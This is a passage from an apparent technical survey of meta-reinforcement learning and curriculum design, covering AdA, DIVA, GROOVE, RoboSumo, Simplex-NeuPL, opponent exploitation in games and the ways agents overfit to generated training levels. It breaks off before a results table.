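AdA never trained on competitive games. The team trained a separate agent on an equal mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players have the same goal. Its partners came from a pool of earlier copies of itself, with a new copy added every 500 million steps. PLR selected the world, the game and the partner together, as MAESTRO does with levels and opponents.

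This agent improved with more trials on almost 90 per cent of held-out cooperative tasks when it played with a copy of itself. In one game, the two copies learned during play to divide the work by passing objects over a wall. Pairs of AdA agents scored much higher than AdA with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as evidence that the agents share the work, but a random partner can also lower the score by getting in the way or triggering a dead-end rule.

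In these games, both players gain when either discovers the hidden rule. An opponent would have reason to conceal what it knows or change its play once the agent had adapted. AdA's results do not show how it would cope with such an opponent.

### DIVA: finding varied tasks without playing them

PLR must test the agent on every candidate task, which takes even longer when each test lasts several trials. If the generator nearly always produces similar tasks, most of that testing is wasted. In *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, Costales and Nikolaidis (2024) propose DIVA, which finds varied tasks by measuring the tasks themselves.

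For race tracks, DIVA measures how much the road turns and where its segments lie. It sorts tracks into a grid by these two features, randomly changes existing tracks, and keeps each new track that fills an empty cell or improves on the track already there. The search starts with tracks from the generator and moves towards the range of features expected at test time. DIVA gets this range from a small sample of feature values, 100 by default, but has no access to the test levels. Once the grid is full, the agent trains on levels drawn from it.

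Costales and Nikolaidis tested DIVA on a grid with a hidden goal, on the potion-mixing game Alchemy, and on single-car racing. They deliberately used generators that produce little variety. On the grid, for example, the goal's row depends on the sum of 24 random numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so most goals end up near the middle. Agents trained with DIVA did much better in all three games than those trained with robust PLR, ACCEL or domain randomisation, even though PLR and ACCEL got extra environment steps to make up for DIVA's search. DIVA's agents also completed more of 20 unfamiliar Formula 1 tracks than agents trained directly on the generator that DIVA used as its target.

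DIVA had information that PLR and ACCEL lacked, because a person chose the features and supplied examples of their values in the test tasks. When an agent must cope with unknown games, people may not know which features matter. Costales and Nikolaidis also ran PLR on the levels DIVA had found, which helped when the features were poorly chosen but made no significant difference when they were well chosen.

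### GROOVE: training the learning rule

AdA adapts through its memory. Another branch of meta-RL trains the rule that updates an agent's weights, so that the rule can later train new agents on other games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses environment selection to train such a rule. The selection is "adversarial" because it chooses environments where the rule has high regret, although the games have no opponents.

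GROOVE builds on Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which the update rule is a neural network that takes an agent's rewards and action probabilities as input and determines how to update the agent's weights. In the inner loop, new agents train with this rule, each on its own grid world. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the rule so that the agents it trains get more reward. GROOVE adds PLR to choose the grid worlds.

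For a learning rule, regret concerns how good an agent becomes by the end of training. Let V(f; θ) be the average return on level θ of an agent that has finished training with rule f. True regret compares f with the best possible rule for that level, which nobody knows. GROOVE uses "algorithmic regret" instead:

regret(f, θ) = V(A; θ) − V(f; θ),

where A is a standard algorithm designed by people, such as A2C. If A2C produces an agent that earns 0.8 and the learned rule produces one that earns 0.3, the regret is 0.5. If a maze is so large that neither agent learns anything in the time allowed, the regret is 0. Each estimate requires training two agents from scratch, whereas PLR for an ordinary student needs only a few games.

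Jackson and colleagues computed the best possible return on their grid worlds and used it to select levels, but comparing with perfect play did worse than comparing with A2C on all four of the simplified Atari games they tested. They suggest that a comparison with perfect play doesn't account for training time and so favours levels that no algorithm could learn quickly. Positive value loss, which PLR often uses for ordinary students, did worse than random selection on three of the four games.

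After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE's rule beat LPG's on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one. Its advantage on new grid worlds came from the harder ones. Agents trained with LPG's rule fell short of 75 per cent of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as agents trained with GROOVE's. Neither learned rule matched the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari. The results show that better training levels can improve a learning rule, but an agent trained with such a rule still needs a full training run on each new game and does not adapt within a few trials.

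### What open environments have confirmed

The original XLand is not public, so other researchers cannot repeat AdA's experiments directly. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023) provides an open grid-world version with similar goals and production rules and millions of ready-made tasks. The agent cannot see the rules or the goal, and the objects move to new positions after every trial, so it cannot just repeat a successful route.

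Their baseline agent resembles AdA but is much simpler, with a plain recurrent memory. With 25 trials per task, it scored well below the optimum, particularly on the hardest fifth of tasks. Three training runs of a trillion steps each, ten times AdA's training, did not close this gap on the most varied set of tasks. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those types. These results are consistent with AdA's finding that a plain recurrent network is not enough, but they do not show that an AdA-style memory would succeed here.

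The value of selecting tasks has better support. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested its learnability score on the meta-RL tasks in XLand-MiniGrid. The method scores many random tasks, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and mixes them with new random tasks during training. Over five runs, it beat both domain randomisation and PLR, with the same computing time as PLR. It also did better on each agent's worst tasks, found by testing the agent on a large random sample and retesting it on the tasks where it had scored lowest. This confirms that selecting tasks can help an agent learn to adapt, but not that AdA's version of PLR is the best way to select them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same learnability score for its curriculum.

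Attention also helps on tasks much narrower than AdA's. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the work that led to AdA, reports that TrMRL, a small Transformer agent, generally outperforms recurrent agents on simulated robots. The survey also describes AdA as a Transformer version of VariBAD, which explicitly estimates which task the agent is facing. AdA's own paper describes no component that does this, so any such estimate would have to form inside AdA's memory.

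Most research has been limited to narrow sets of tasks because of cost, according to *XLand-100B* (2024), and recent work still uses them. *METTA* (2026) tests its agent on a simulated runner that has to discover its target speed, on robot-arm tasks, and on mazes with a reward only at the goal. Language models allow a broader test. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. The model's text context serves as its memory, so the training principle is the same as AdA's.

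These open studies support AdA's choice of attention and task selection, but none repeats its comparison with people or its experiments with a teacher at the scale of hundreds of millions of parameters. The evidence for AdA's human-like speed of adaptation still comes from one team's results in a private environment.

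## Meta-reinforcement learning for unfamiliar opponents

An opponent can change its play as soon as the agent has adapted, unlike a hidden rule in XLand, which works the same way however often the agent tests it. An agent that remembers earlier rounds can find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses, but to do so it usually has to give up the protection against exploitation that equilibrium play provides.

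### Exploitation against safety

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. An agent that always plays paper wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 20 per cent, for an average of 0.4 points per round. An agent that plays each move a third of the time averages 0.

Now the opponent switches to 60 per cent scissors. If the agent still plays paper, it loses 0.4 points per round. Against an opponent that played only scissors, it would lose a full point per round, so it would lose the roughly 40 points it earned over 100 profitable rounds in just 40 rounds.

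There are also strategies in between:

| Agent's strategy | Against 60% rock | After the switch to 60% scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain at a third of the risk, because rock protects it against scissors. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes one way to find such compromises, called the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that the opponent behaves as modeled with probability q and otherwise plays the best response to the agent's strategy. With q = 0.7, the middle strategy averages 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.09 points per round, while always playing paper averages −0.02. In this example, the middle strategy is best for any q between 5/9 and 5/6. Below that range, the agent should play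 all three moves with equal probability, and above it, always play paper.

The agent also has to discover the bias before it can use it. A player who mixes the moves equally will still choose rock at least six times in ten rounds about 8 per cent of the time, so an agent that adapts after ten rounds will sometimes try to exploit a bias that does not exist. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies this trade-off in poker, warns that a best response can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

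Safe opponent exploitation tries to profit from an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that existing methods usually need a known equilibrium, whereas agents for large poker games have only an approximation. Their method therefore guarantees a lower value, the worst result that the approximate strategy could suffer. Most meta-RL agents have neither guarantee, because they train for the highest average return against their training opponents.

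### RoboSumo: learning to keep up with an improving opponent

In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) made what they describe as the first attempt to use meta-learning against changing opponents. In their game, RoboSumo, two simulated multi-legged robots wrestle in a ring. A robot wins by pushing the other out or making its body touch the ground. The same two robots play many rounds, and both may change their policies between rounds.

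Unlike AdA, the RoboSumo agents change their weights during the test, using an update that they learned in training:

1. The agent, with weights θ, plays several bouts against one saved version of an opponent.
2. It adjusts its weights to φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the negative of its return in those bouts and α sets the size of the step. The experiments used three such steps in a row.
3. The agent plays the opponent's next version with the weights φ.
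4. The outer loop changes θ and α to improve the result of step 3.

The agent is scored against the opponent's next version, so training favours updates that prepare it for that version. Every update starts from θ, because training became unstable when each update started from the result of the previous one.

To test the agents, Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained three new opponents through self-play and saved their policies along the way. In each round, the agent faced a later version of its opponent. The opponent had practised for 90 bouts between versions, while the agent got only three bouts per round. In most pairings, the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 bouts. Win rates often fell for agents that did not adapt, relied on recurrent memory, or continued ordinary training ("tracking").

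The advantage of meta-learning is speed. Given more than 50 bouts per round, agents that used tracking also learned to compete with the new opponents. The meta-learning agents did about equally well with 3 bouts and with 90, because they always take three steps from the same starting point and cannot make much use of extra experience.

These opponents changed in a prerecorded way, regardless of what the agent did. In a further experiment, both sides adapted. Al-Shedivat and colleagues ran 1,000 games of 100 rounds between random pairs drawn from 105 agents. The agents covered three body types, seven combinations of network and adaptation method, and five amounts of training. Agents with a recurrent network had the highest ratings, and within each type of body and network, the meta-learning agents ranked above the others.

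The researchers then made ten copies of every agent and ran a form of natural selection on the 1,050 copies. In each of ten generations, they matched 1,000 random pairs, removed the losers and duplicated the winners. The meta-learning agents came to dominate. This selection only changes how many copies of each agent exist, so the result confirms that the meta-learners win more often among these agents, all of which had trained against the same pool.

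Training with this method was about ten times slower than for the other agents, because the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner updates. The method also relies on frequent rewards during the test itself, such as points for moving towards the opponent. Al-Shedivat and colleagues expect it to fail if the only rewards are for winning and losing. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to two poker games and a grid version of soccer, with an algorithm that generates the training opponents.

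### Simplex-NeuPL: a response to every known mixture

PSRO trains one best response to each mixture it selects, so a player has no suitable policy for any other mixture. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) trains a single network to respond to any mixture of the policies in a pool. Its method, Simplex-NeuPL, gives the network what the agent has observed so far and the mixture, written as a list of probabilities σ over the policies. The opponent draws one policy from σ at the start of a game and keeps it until the end. In some training games σ is a mixture that PSRO would select, and in the rest it is random. The same network also plays the policies in the pool.

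The agent knows the odds but not the draw, so it can do better by working out which policy it is facing. Bayes' rule gives the ideal calculation:

P(policy j | observations) ∝ σⱼ · P(observations | policy j).

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be following either of two policies, and the first collects rocks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and the second at 20 per cent. After the opponent collects one rock, the probability that it is following the first policy rises from 50 to 80 per cent. After a second rock, it rises to 94 per cent. The network in Simplex-NeuPL learns something close to this calculation without being programmed to, because doing so increases its reward.

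Liu and colleagues checked this in a five-card version of the bidding game goofspiel, where they could compute both the exact best response and the exact probabilities. With the true σ, the network earned nearly as much as the exact best response. A separate network, which had no influence on play, estimated the opponent's identity from the agent's internal state, and its estimates closely followed Bayes' rule.

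They also used running-with-scissors, in which two players walk around collecting rocks, paper and scissors before a confrontation. They compared the network with the equilibrium mixture of eight policies in the pool. The equilibrium mixture cannot lose on average to any mixture of those eight, but it commits to one policy at the start of each game. The network earned much more against random mixtures, even when σ gave all eight equal probability, because players can watch each other before the confrontation. In goofspiel, where every card counts immediately, the network did no better than the equilibrium mixture when σ gave it no useful odds.

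The claim of optimality applies only if training has fully succeeded and opponents are drawn from the pool with the probabilities given to the network, σ. It doesn't guarantee good play when σ is wrong. If σ assigns all the probability to one policy, the network's response can be as one-sided as playing paper every time in rock-paper-scissors. The claim also doesn't cover opponents that change policy mid-game.

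Liu and colleagues tested the network on opponents outside the pool by having it play against a second, separately trained set of policies. The network treated each unfamiliar policy as a blend of the most similar policies in its original pool. This worked early in the game, but the network had difficulty identifying the opponent in the minority of games that lasted longer. The two pools were also fairly alike. Both started from the same initial policy and developed specialists in rock, paper and scissors. An opponent unlike any policy in the original pool would be a harder test, because the network can only respond to it as if it resembled those policies.

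Poker offers some evidence that agents can apply what they learn about opponents to players outside the training pool. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tests a poker agent with and without access to the hands it has already played against the same opponent. Hiding those hands removed roughly half of what the agent gained from exploiting its opponents, and the loss was slightly larger against opponents from outside the training pool. This suggests that the agent recognises general types of player. The paper treats the difference as a lower bound on the value of remembering past hands, but it could also overstate that value, since a network that learned to rely on past hands may play unusually badly without them.

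### MAGE: varied and fixed opponents

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, Qwen3-4B, to adapt over three games against the same opponent. After each game, the model writes down its mistakes and a plan, and it can read these notes during the next game. The reward for each game is the improvement over the previous one. If the three results are −10, 0 and 10, the rewards are −10, 10 and 10, which add up to the final result. The model can therefore use the early games to probe its opponent, although discounting still gives the first result some weight.

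In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents were search programs, players with a fixed preference for certain patterns, and random players. Against the search program MCTS-100, MAGE reached a success rate of 67.2 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for LAMER, an earlier meta-RL method that rewards the results of all the games, and 41.4 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. In Kuhn poker, MAGE and ordinary reinforcement learning both reached 65.6 per cent, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical limit against those opponents. A careful tic-tac-toe player can exploit opponents by setting traps without ever allowing a loss. Safety and exploitation do conflict in Kuhn poker, where adapting over several games brought no measurable advantage.

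Yang and colleagues also varied the opponents that the model trained against in tic-tac-toe:

- **Varied or fixed.** A model that trained against a single opponent did slightly better against MCTS-100. Against MCTS-1000, a stronger program that neither model had met, the model with varied opponents reached a 100 per cent draw rate sooner.
- **Balanced or skewed.** With half the training games against search programs and half against pattern and random players, the success rate was 67.2 per cent. With a mix skewed towards pattern players it was 57.8 per cent.
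- **Separate or mixed comparison groups.** Training compares each result with others to judge how good it was. When Yang and colleagues compared only results against the same type of opponent, the rate was 67.2 per cent. When they put different types in one group, it fell to 54.7 per cent, probably because a win against a random player then looks as impressive as one against a search program.

The first comparison is consistent with the case for varied training, but MCTS-1000 is a stronger version of a training opponent, so it tests the model against greater strength more than against an unfamiliar style. The second may have a simpler explanation, since the skewed mix gave the model less practice against the kind of opponent in the test.

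The way Yang and colleagues measure success also makes adaptation look stronger. They count a success if the model succeeds at least once in its first k games, so the success rate rises with k even for a player that learns nothing. Against MCTS-1000, the draw rate rose from 81.2 per cent to 100 per cent. If they counted draws in the same way, a player with a constant 81.2 per cent chance of a draw in each game would reach 99.3 per cent by the third game. The comparisons between training methods remain useful because the same measure applies to all of them.

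### Adaptation can be exploited

When an agent adapts in a predictable way, its opponent can use this to its advantage. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1.

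In one study, an agent first trained against a wide range of simple co-players, each of which decided at random with probabilities that depended on the previous round. The agent had to infer from play which kind it was facing, and it learned to find the best response within a single game. A new agent then trained against a frozen copy of the first and learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share.

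In a simple version, the extorter always defects after the other player defects, and cooperates 80 per cent of the time after the other player cooperates. A player who always cooperates averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per round, compared with 0 for always defecting and 0.3 for alternating. The other player's best response is therefore to cooperate, which gives the extorter 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 per round. In one version of the experiment, the trained extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 each player gets from mutual cooperation.

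When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although with one of the two learning algorithms some pairs later fell back into defection. Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of simple co-players and other learners also ended up cooperating. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple co-players or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended in mutual defection, so cooperation depended on the agents having to infer who their co-player was.

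The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, so the result has limited implications for competitive games. Extortion works because the victim does better by giving in than by refusing, and mutual extortion can end in cooperation because both players gain from cooperating. Players in a zero-sum game have no joint gain to divide, but being predictable is still dangerous. An agent in rock-paper-scissors that always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one will lose every round to an opponent that notices the pattern. Weis and colleagues did not test how easily their adapting agents could be manipulated in a zero-sum game.

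*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an update rule to influence how the other player learns, which is called opponent shaping. The method, DUOS, changes the agent's policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner came to cooperate with DUOS in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. With DUOS's policy frozen after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent, so the effect came from the change in DUOS's policy over time. Two copies of DUOS playing each other ended up cooperating almost all the time.

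Most of the games in that study are also not zero-sum, so the high scores partly reflect successful cooperation. The exception is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. DUOS beat every opponent in that game. Further training against agents that had learned to beat it reduced its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, so an agent can adapt to its opponents and also become harder to exploit, at least in a game with two moves. Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for most of their games, although the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma also worked reasonably well in two others.

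### Generated environments, opponents and adaptation together

No published study appears to combine environments selected for the student, competitive opponents and meta-RL. MAESTRO combines the first two but does not train its student to adapt over several rounds. AdA selects tasks and trains its agent to adapt, but its multi-agent games are cooperative. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* includes rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with unknown habits, but only as a training game, not as one of its unseen test games.

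The nearest match is *Lux AI Season 3*, a competition that Tao, Kumar and colleagues designed to test adaptation. Two teams play five games in a row on a map with hidden properties. The organisers expected the strongest agents to give up some performance in the first game to explore, then use what they had learned to win the other four.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HORIZON for this game. The game randomises the terrain, the sensor range and the locations that score points, then keeps them fixed for all five matches. HORIZON has a fast memory that it clears after each match and a slow one that it keeps. It earns a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, and the bonus shrinks from match to match. It switches between aggressive, defensive, territorial and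 economic styles of play according to its estimate of the opponent's type.

HORIZON won more often than recurrent agents and agents without memory, and had a larger measured gain from adaptation. But the game sets its maps and hidden rules by domain randomisation, and the map, hidden rules and opponent all stay the same over the five matches. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from knowing the opponent. A test that replaced the opponent after the third match and kept the map would help to separate adaptation to the opponent from adaptation to the map.

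*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested policies in a game with more than two players, where the tasks, maps and opponents were all new. But the policies received a description of their goal and did not have to discover it over repeated attempts.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generates both the layout and the hidden rules of games that mix cooperation with competition. The researchers let five existing language models adapt to the games and to one another over five trials, without training them. Almost every model improved between the first and second trials of a river-cleaning game. In a harvesting game, Claude Opus 5.5 learned to let apples regrow when it played with copies of itself, but stopped doing so among other models that picked the trees bare.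 Guo and colleagues say that training agents to adapt to such hidden settings is an open challenge.

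## Overfitting to the generated tasks

An agent's training score can keep rising while the agent gets no better at the tasks its developers care about. This happens in at least four ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the scores.

| Failure | Where the agent does well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising levels | Levels it trained on | New levels from the same generator |
| Narrow range | New levels from the same generator | Levels the generator rarely or never produces |
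| Curriculum shift | The mix of levels the curriculum selects | The mix it will meet in use |
| Narrow adaptation | Repeated attempts at familiar kinds of task | Repeated attempts at a new kind of task |

An agent can have several of these problems at once. If it scores badly even on the levels the curriculum currently selects, the cause may be something other than overfitting, such as the loss of learning ability that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found in Kinetix.

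### Memorising particular levels

*How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes small mazes in which a trail of green tiles leads to the goal. The agent sees only the tiles next to it. One training maze also has a shortcut. The agent can recognise this maze from its first observation, so it learns to take the shortcut instead of following the trail. In a new maze that looks the same at the start, it takes the remembered route and fails.

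Mutual information, I, measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. It is 0 if the behaviour reveals nothing. With 200 equally likely levels, it reaches its maximum of ln 200, or about 5.3, if the behaviour always identifies the level. The generalisation gap is the average return on the N training levels minus the average return on new levels from the same source, and it obeys the bound

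gap ≤ √(2D²I / N),

where D is the width of the range in which average returns can lie. With D = 1, N = 200 and I = 5.3, the gap can be at most 0.23. Four times as many levels would halve this limit if I stayed the same.

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of training levels affects memorisation. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which level the agent was playing, based on the activity inside its network. Random guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time.

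| Levels chosen for training | Classifier accuracy | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 49% | 153 | 100 |
| Largest errors in predicted return | 35% | 170 | 130 |
| Hardest for the classifier to identify | 19% | 113 | 97 |

The scores are averages over all the games and five runs, scaled so that equal sampling scores 100 on new levels. The second row is a form of PLR. Replaying selected levels reduced memorisation here, although it might seem likely to encourage it.

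Suppose two levels look identical at the start, and the agent's average return is 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. If the value network cannot distinguish them, its best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 on both. The error can reach zero only if the network distinguishes the two levels. A small error can therefore indicate memorisation, and PLR trains the agent less on levels where the error is small.

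A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels is useful only if the agent also plays well. The third method had the smallest gap but also the lowest score on new levels, because its agents learned less overall.

The benefit of PLR varied between games. In Bigfish, where the background identifies some levels, PLR reduced classifier accuracy from 66.5 to 17.2 per cent and raised the score on new levels from 4.2 to 11.5. In Maze, where the whole layout is always visible, classifier accuracy was above 60 per cent under every method, and PLR made no significant difference to the score.

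The classifier shows only that information about the level is present in the network, not that the agent acts on it. But across all games and methods, agents whose networks revealed more about the level tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

### What a test from the same generator misses

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator can show whether it memorised its training levels, but cannot show whether those levels covered too narrow a range. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the agent fails only on a kind of level that makes up a share ε of the generator's output, that weakness lowers its average test score by at most ε.

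In LaserTag, ε can be tiny. A ten-cell walled corridor fits into a 15×15 grid in 156 places, but a random grid at the maximum wall density has only about a 1 in 7 million chance of containing one. A test of 10,000 such grids has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of including such a corridor, so an agent that gets stuck in corridors would almost certainly pass.

Human designers include corridors deliberately, which is one reason to test on human-designed levels, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with MAESTRO. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, show how much the choice of test can matter. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, with five runs for each combination of robot and curriculum. Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, describe each training terrain. They tested the robots on random terrain at a quarter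 of full difficulty, and on structured terrain that no curriculum had used, such as staircases, trenches and waves.

| Robot | Curriculum | Success on random terrain | Success on structured terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Easy random levels | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Go1 | Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Barkour | ACCEL with learning progress | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum | 60.1% | 42.8% |
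| Barkour | Selection by learnability | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The terrain curriculum gives robots harder ground when at least half of them succeed and easier ground when they make little progress. On Barkour, it matched ACCEL on random terrain but beat it by 12.7 points on structured terrain. Selection by learnability did badly on random terrain but had the best result of any method on structured terrain. For three of the five robots, testing on random terrain alone would have led to a different choice of best method.

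A low score on human-designed levels can also mean that those levels are harder. Comparing two methods that do equally well on random levels, as in the first two rows of the table, largely avoids this problem.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* used both kinds of test for AdA, with 1,000 held-out tasks from the training generator and 58 that people wrote. The tool-use task that AdA failed was one of the 58. XLand's generator produces such tasks so rarely that the failure would hardly have affected the average on the generated tests.

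Hand-written tests are also limited because they are few and cover only what their designers thought of. AdA's hand-written tests used the same objects and rules as its training tasks, so they provide little evidence of how it would do in a different simulator. And if researchers keep choosing between methods by their scores on the same small set of tests, the methods they choose will gradually overfit to it.

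### When the curriculum teaches a different task

Adding generated levels makes memorisation harder, but it can also change what the agent learns. Garcin and colleagues (2024) designed a maze task to show this. The agent sees only a small area around itself and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is more common near the goal and lava less common, so a good agent heads for moss. The researchers built 512 starting levels that follow this pattern.

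A generator that places tiles at random ignores the pattern. It can even produce levels where lava is more common near the goal, and an agent trained on those learns the opposite habit. DRED (data-regularised environment design) therefore learns from the starting levels what a suitable level looks like:

1. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, trains on the 512 levels. One network compresses a level into a short list of numbers, and the other turns such lists back into levels.
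2. DRED takes two starting levels, blends their lists and converts the result into a new level.
3. The agent plays the new level without learning from it. The level enters the store if the agent solves it at least once and its score is high enough.
4. Training begins with the starting levels and gradually draws more from the whole store.

Garcin and colleagues compared DRED with other methods over five runs. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

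| Method | Starting levels | New levels of the same kind | Unusual levels | Levels nine times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting levels, chosen equally | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| Starting levels, chosen by PLR | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Domain randomisation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| Robust PLR | 28 | 29 | 19 | 2 |
| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| ACCEL, beginning with the starting levels | 66 | 57 | 41 | 13 |
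| DRED with ACCEL's random edits | 98 | 89 | 80 | 34 |
| DRED with the learned generator | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 |

Agents that trained only on the starting levels solved almost all of them but fewer than 80 per cent of the new ones, a sign that they had memorised the starting levels. ACCEL's agents did about equally badly on both, so their generalisation gap was close to zero. To detect overfitting to the generated levels, Garcin and colleagues use the shift gap, which is the average return on the curriculum's mix of levels minus the average return on the starting levels. For ACCEL it was 0.66. Its agents averaged 0.27 on the starting levels, so they must have averaged about 0.93 on the levels that ACCEL selected.

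The learned generator accounts for only part of DRED's success. ACCEL solved 57 per cent of the new levels when it began with the starting levels. DRED with the same random edits differed only in introducing the edited levels gradually, and it solved 89 per cent. With the learned generator instead of random edits, DRED solved 95 per cent, but this improvement on the new levels was not statistically significant.

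DRED also had the advantage of receiving examples of the target levels, which ordinary ACCEL, robust PLR and domain randomisation did not. The experiment shows that such examples are useful when only some of the possible levels matter, but not that ACCEL is a poor method when every solvable level counts.

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) found a similar problem in a box-pushing puzzle. Four curriculum generators could make practice tasks misleading by changing the colour of the boxes, and agents trained with these generators failed to learn the target task. After the researchers removed the misleading tasks, agents trained with the same generators learned the target task faster than agents trained only on that task.

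A shift in the training levels is not always harmful. In the robot study, domain randomisation trained the robots on full-difficulty random terrain, but for all five robots it performed significantly worse on that terrain than the best method. Easier ground let the robots learn to walk first. The shift was probably harmful in the lava and moss task but not here because walking on gentle slopes also helps on steep ones, whereas heading for lava is wrong when the goal is near moss.

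### Learning the wrong odds

A curriculum can mislead an agent even if every level it selects is realistic. Suppose a prize is behind the left of two doors 70 per cent of the time, and the agent cannot tell which door hides it. Always going left wins 70 per cent of the time.

An agent that goes left has regret only on levels where the prize is on the right, so a regret-based curriculum selects more of those levels. If the curriculum puts the prize on the left only 40 per cent of the time, the agent will learn to go right, because that wins 60 per cent of its training games. In actual use, where the prize is on the left 70 per cent of the time, going right will win only 30 per cent of games. Even at the minimax-regret equilibrium, the agent would toss a coin, as in the T-maze, and win only half the time.

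Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It harms the agent only when the agent must act before it can find out the hidden fact. If the agent could see the prize through a window, the training odds would not matter, provided the curriculum still included both cases.

The simplest remedy is to take the hidden fact out of the curriculum's control and place the prize on the left with a fixed probability of 70 per cent. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice 70 per cent of the time and earns 3 when it is right. The banana is right the other 30 per cent of the time and earns 10. Choosing the banana is therefore better on average, earning 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple.

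Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually right, and its agents did worst. When the odds for each fruit stayed fixed and the curriculum controlled only the rooms, agents learned to solve more complicated layouts. But keeping such odds fixed also stops the curriculum from giving extra practice in rare conditions, such as ice on a road.

### How SAMPLR corrects the odds

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose any levels it likes and corrects what the agent learns from them:

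1. The curriculum picks a level, and the agent plays it up to some point.
2. SAMPLR calculates how likely each value of the hidden fact is, given what the agent has observed and how often each value occurs in reality.
3. It draws a value with those probabilities, sets up a second simulator to match, and carries out the agent's action there.
4. The agent learns from the reward and the next state in the second simulator.

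Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. If θ′ is the hidden fact and τ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, then

P(θ′ | τ) ∝ P(θ′) · P(τ | θ′),

where P(θ′) is the real frequency, not the curriculum's. Suppose the agent hears a sound from the right, and such sounds come from the prize's side 60 per cent of the time. The weight for left is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the weight for right is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the prize is on the left with a probability of 61 per cent. With the curriculum's odds, the answer would be 31 per cent. SAMPLR rewards going left 61 per cent of the time in this situation, even if the prize on the selected level is on the right.

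Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR on a racing game with invisible ice. The share of icy track varied and averaged about 6 per cent. The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten runs.

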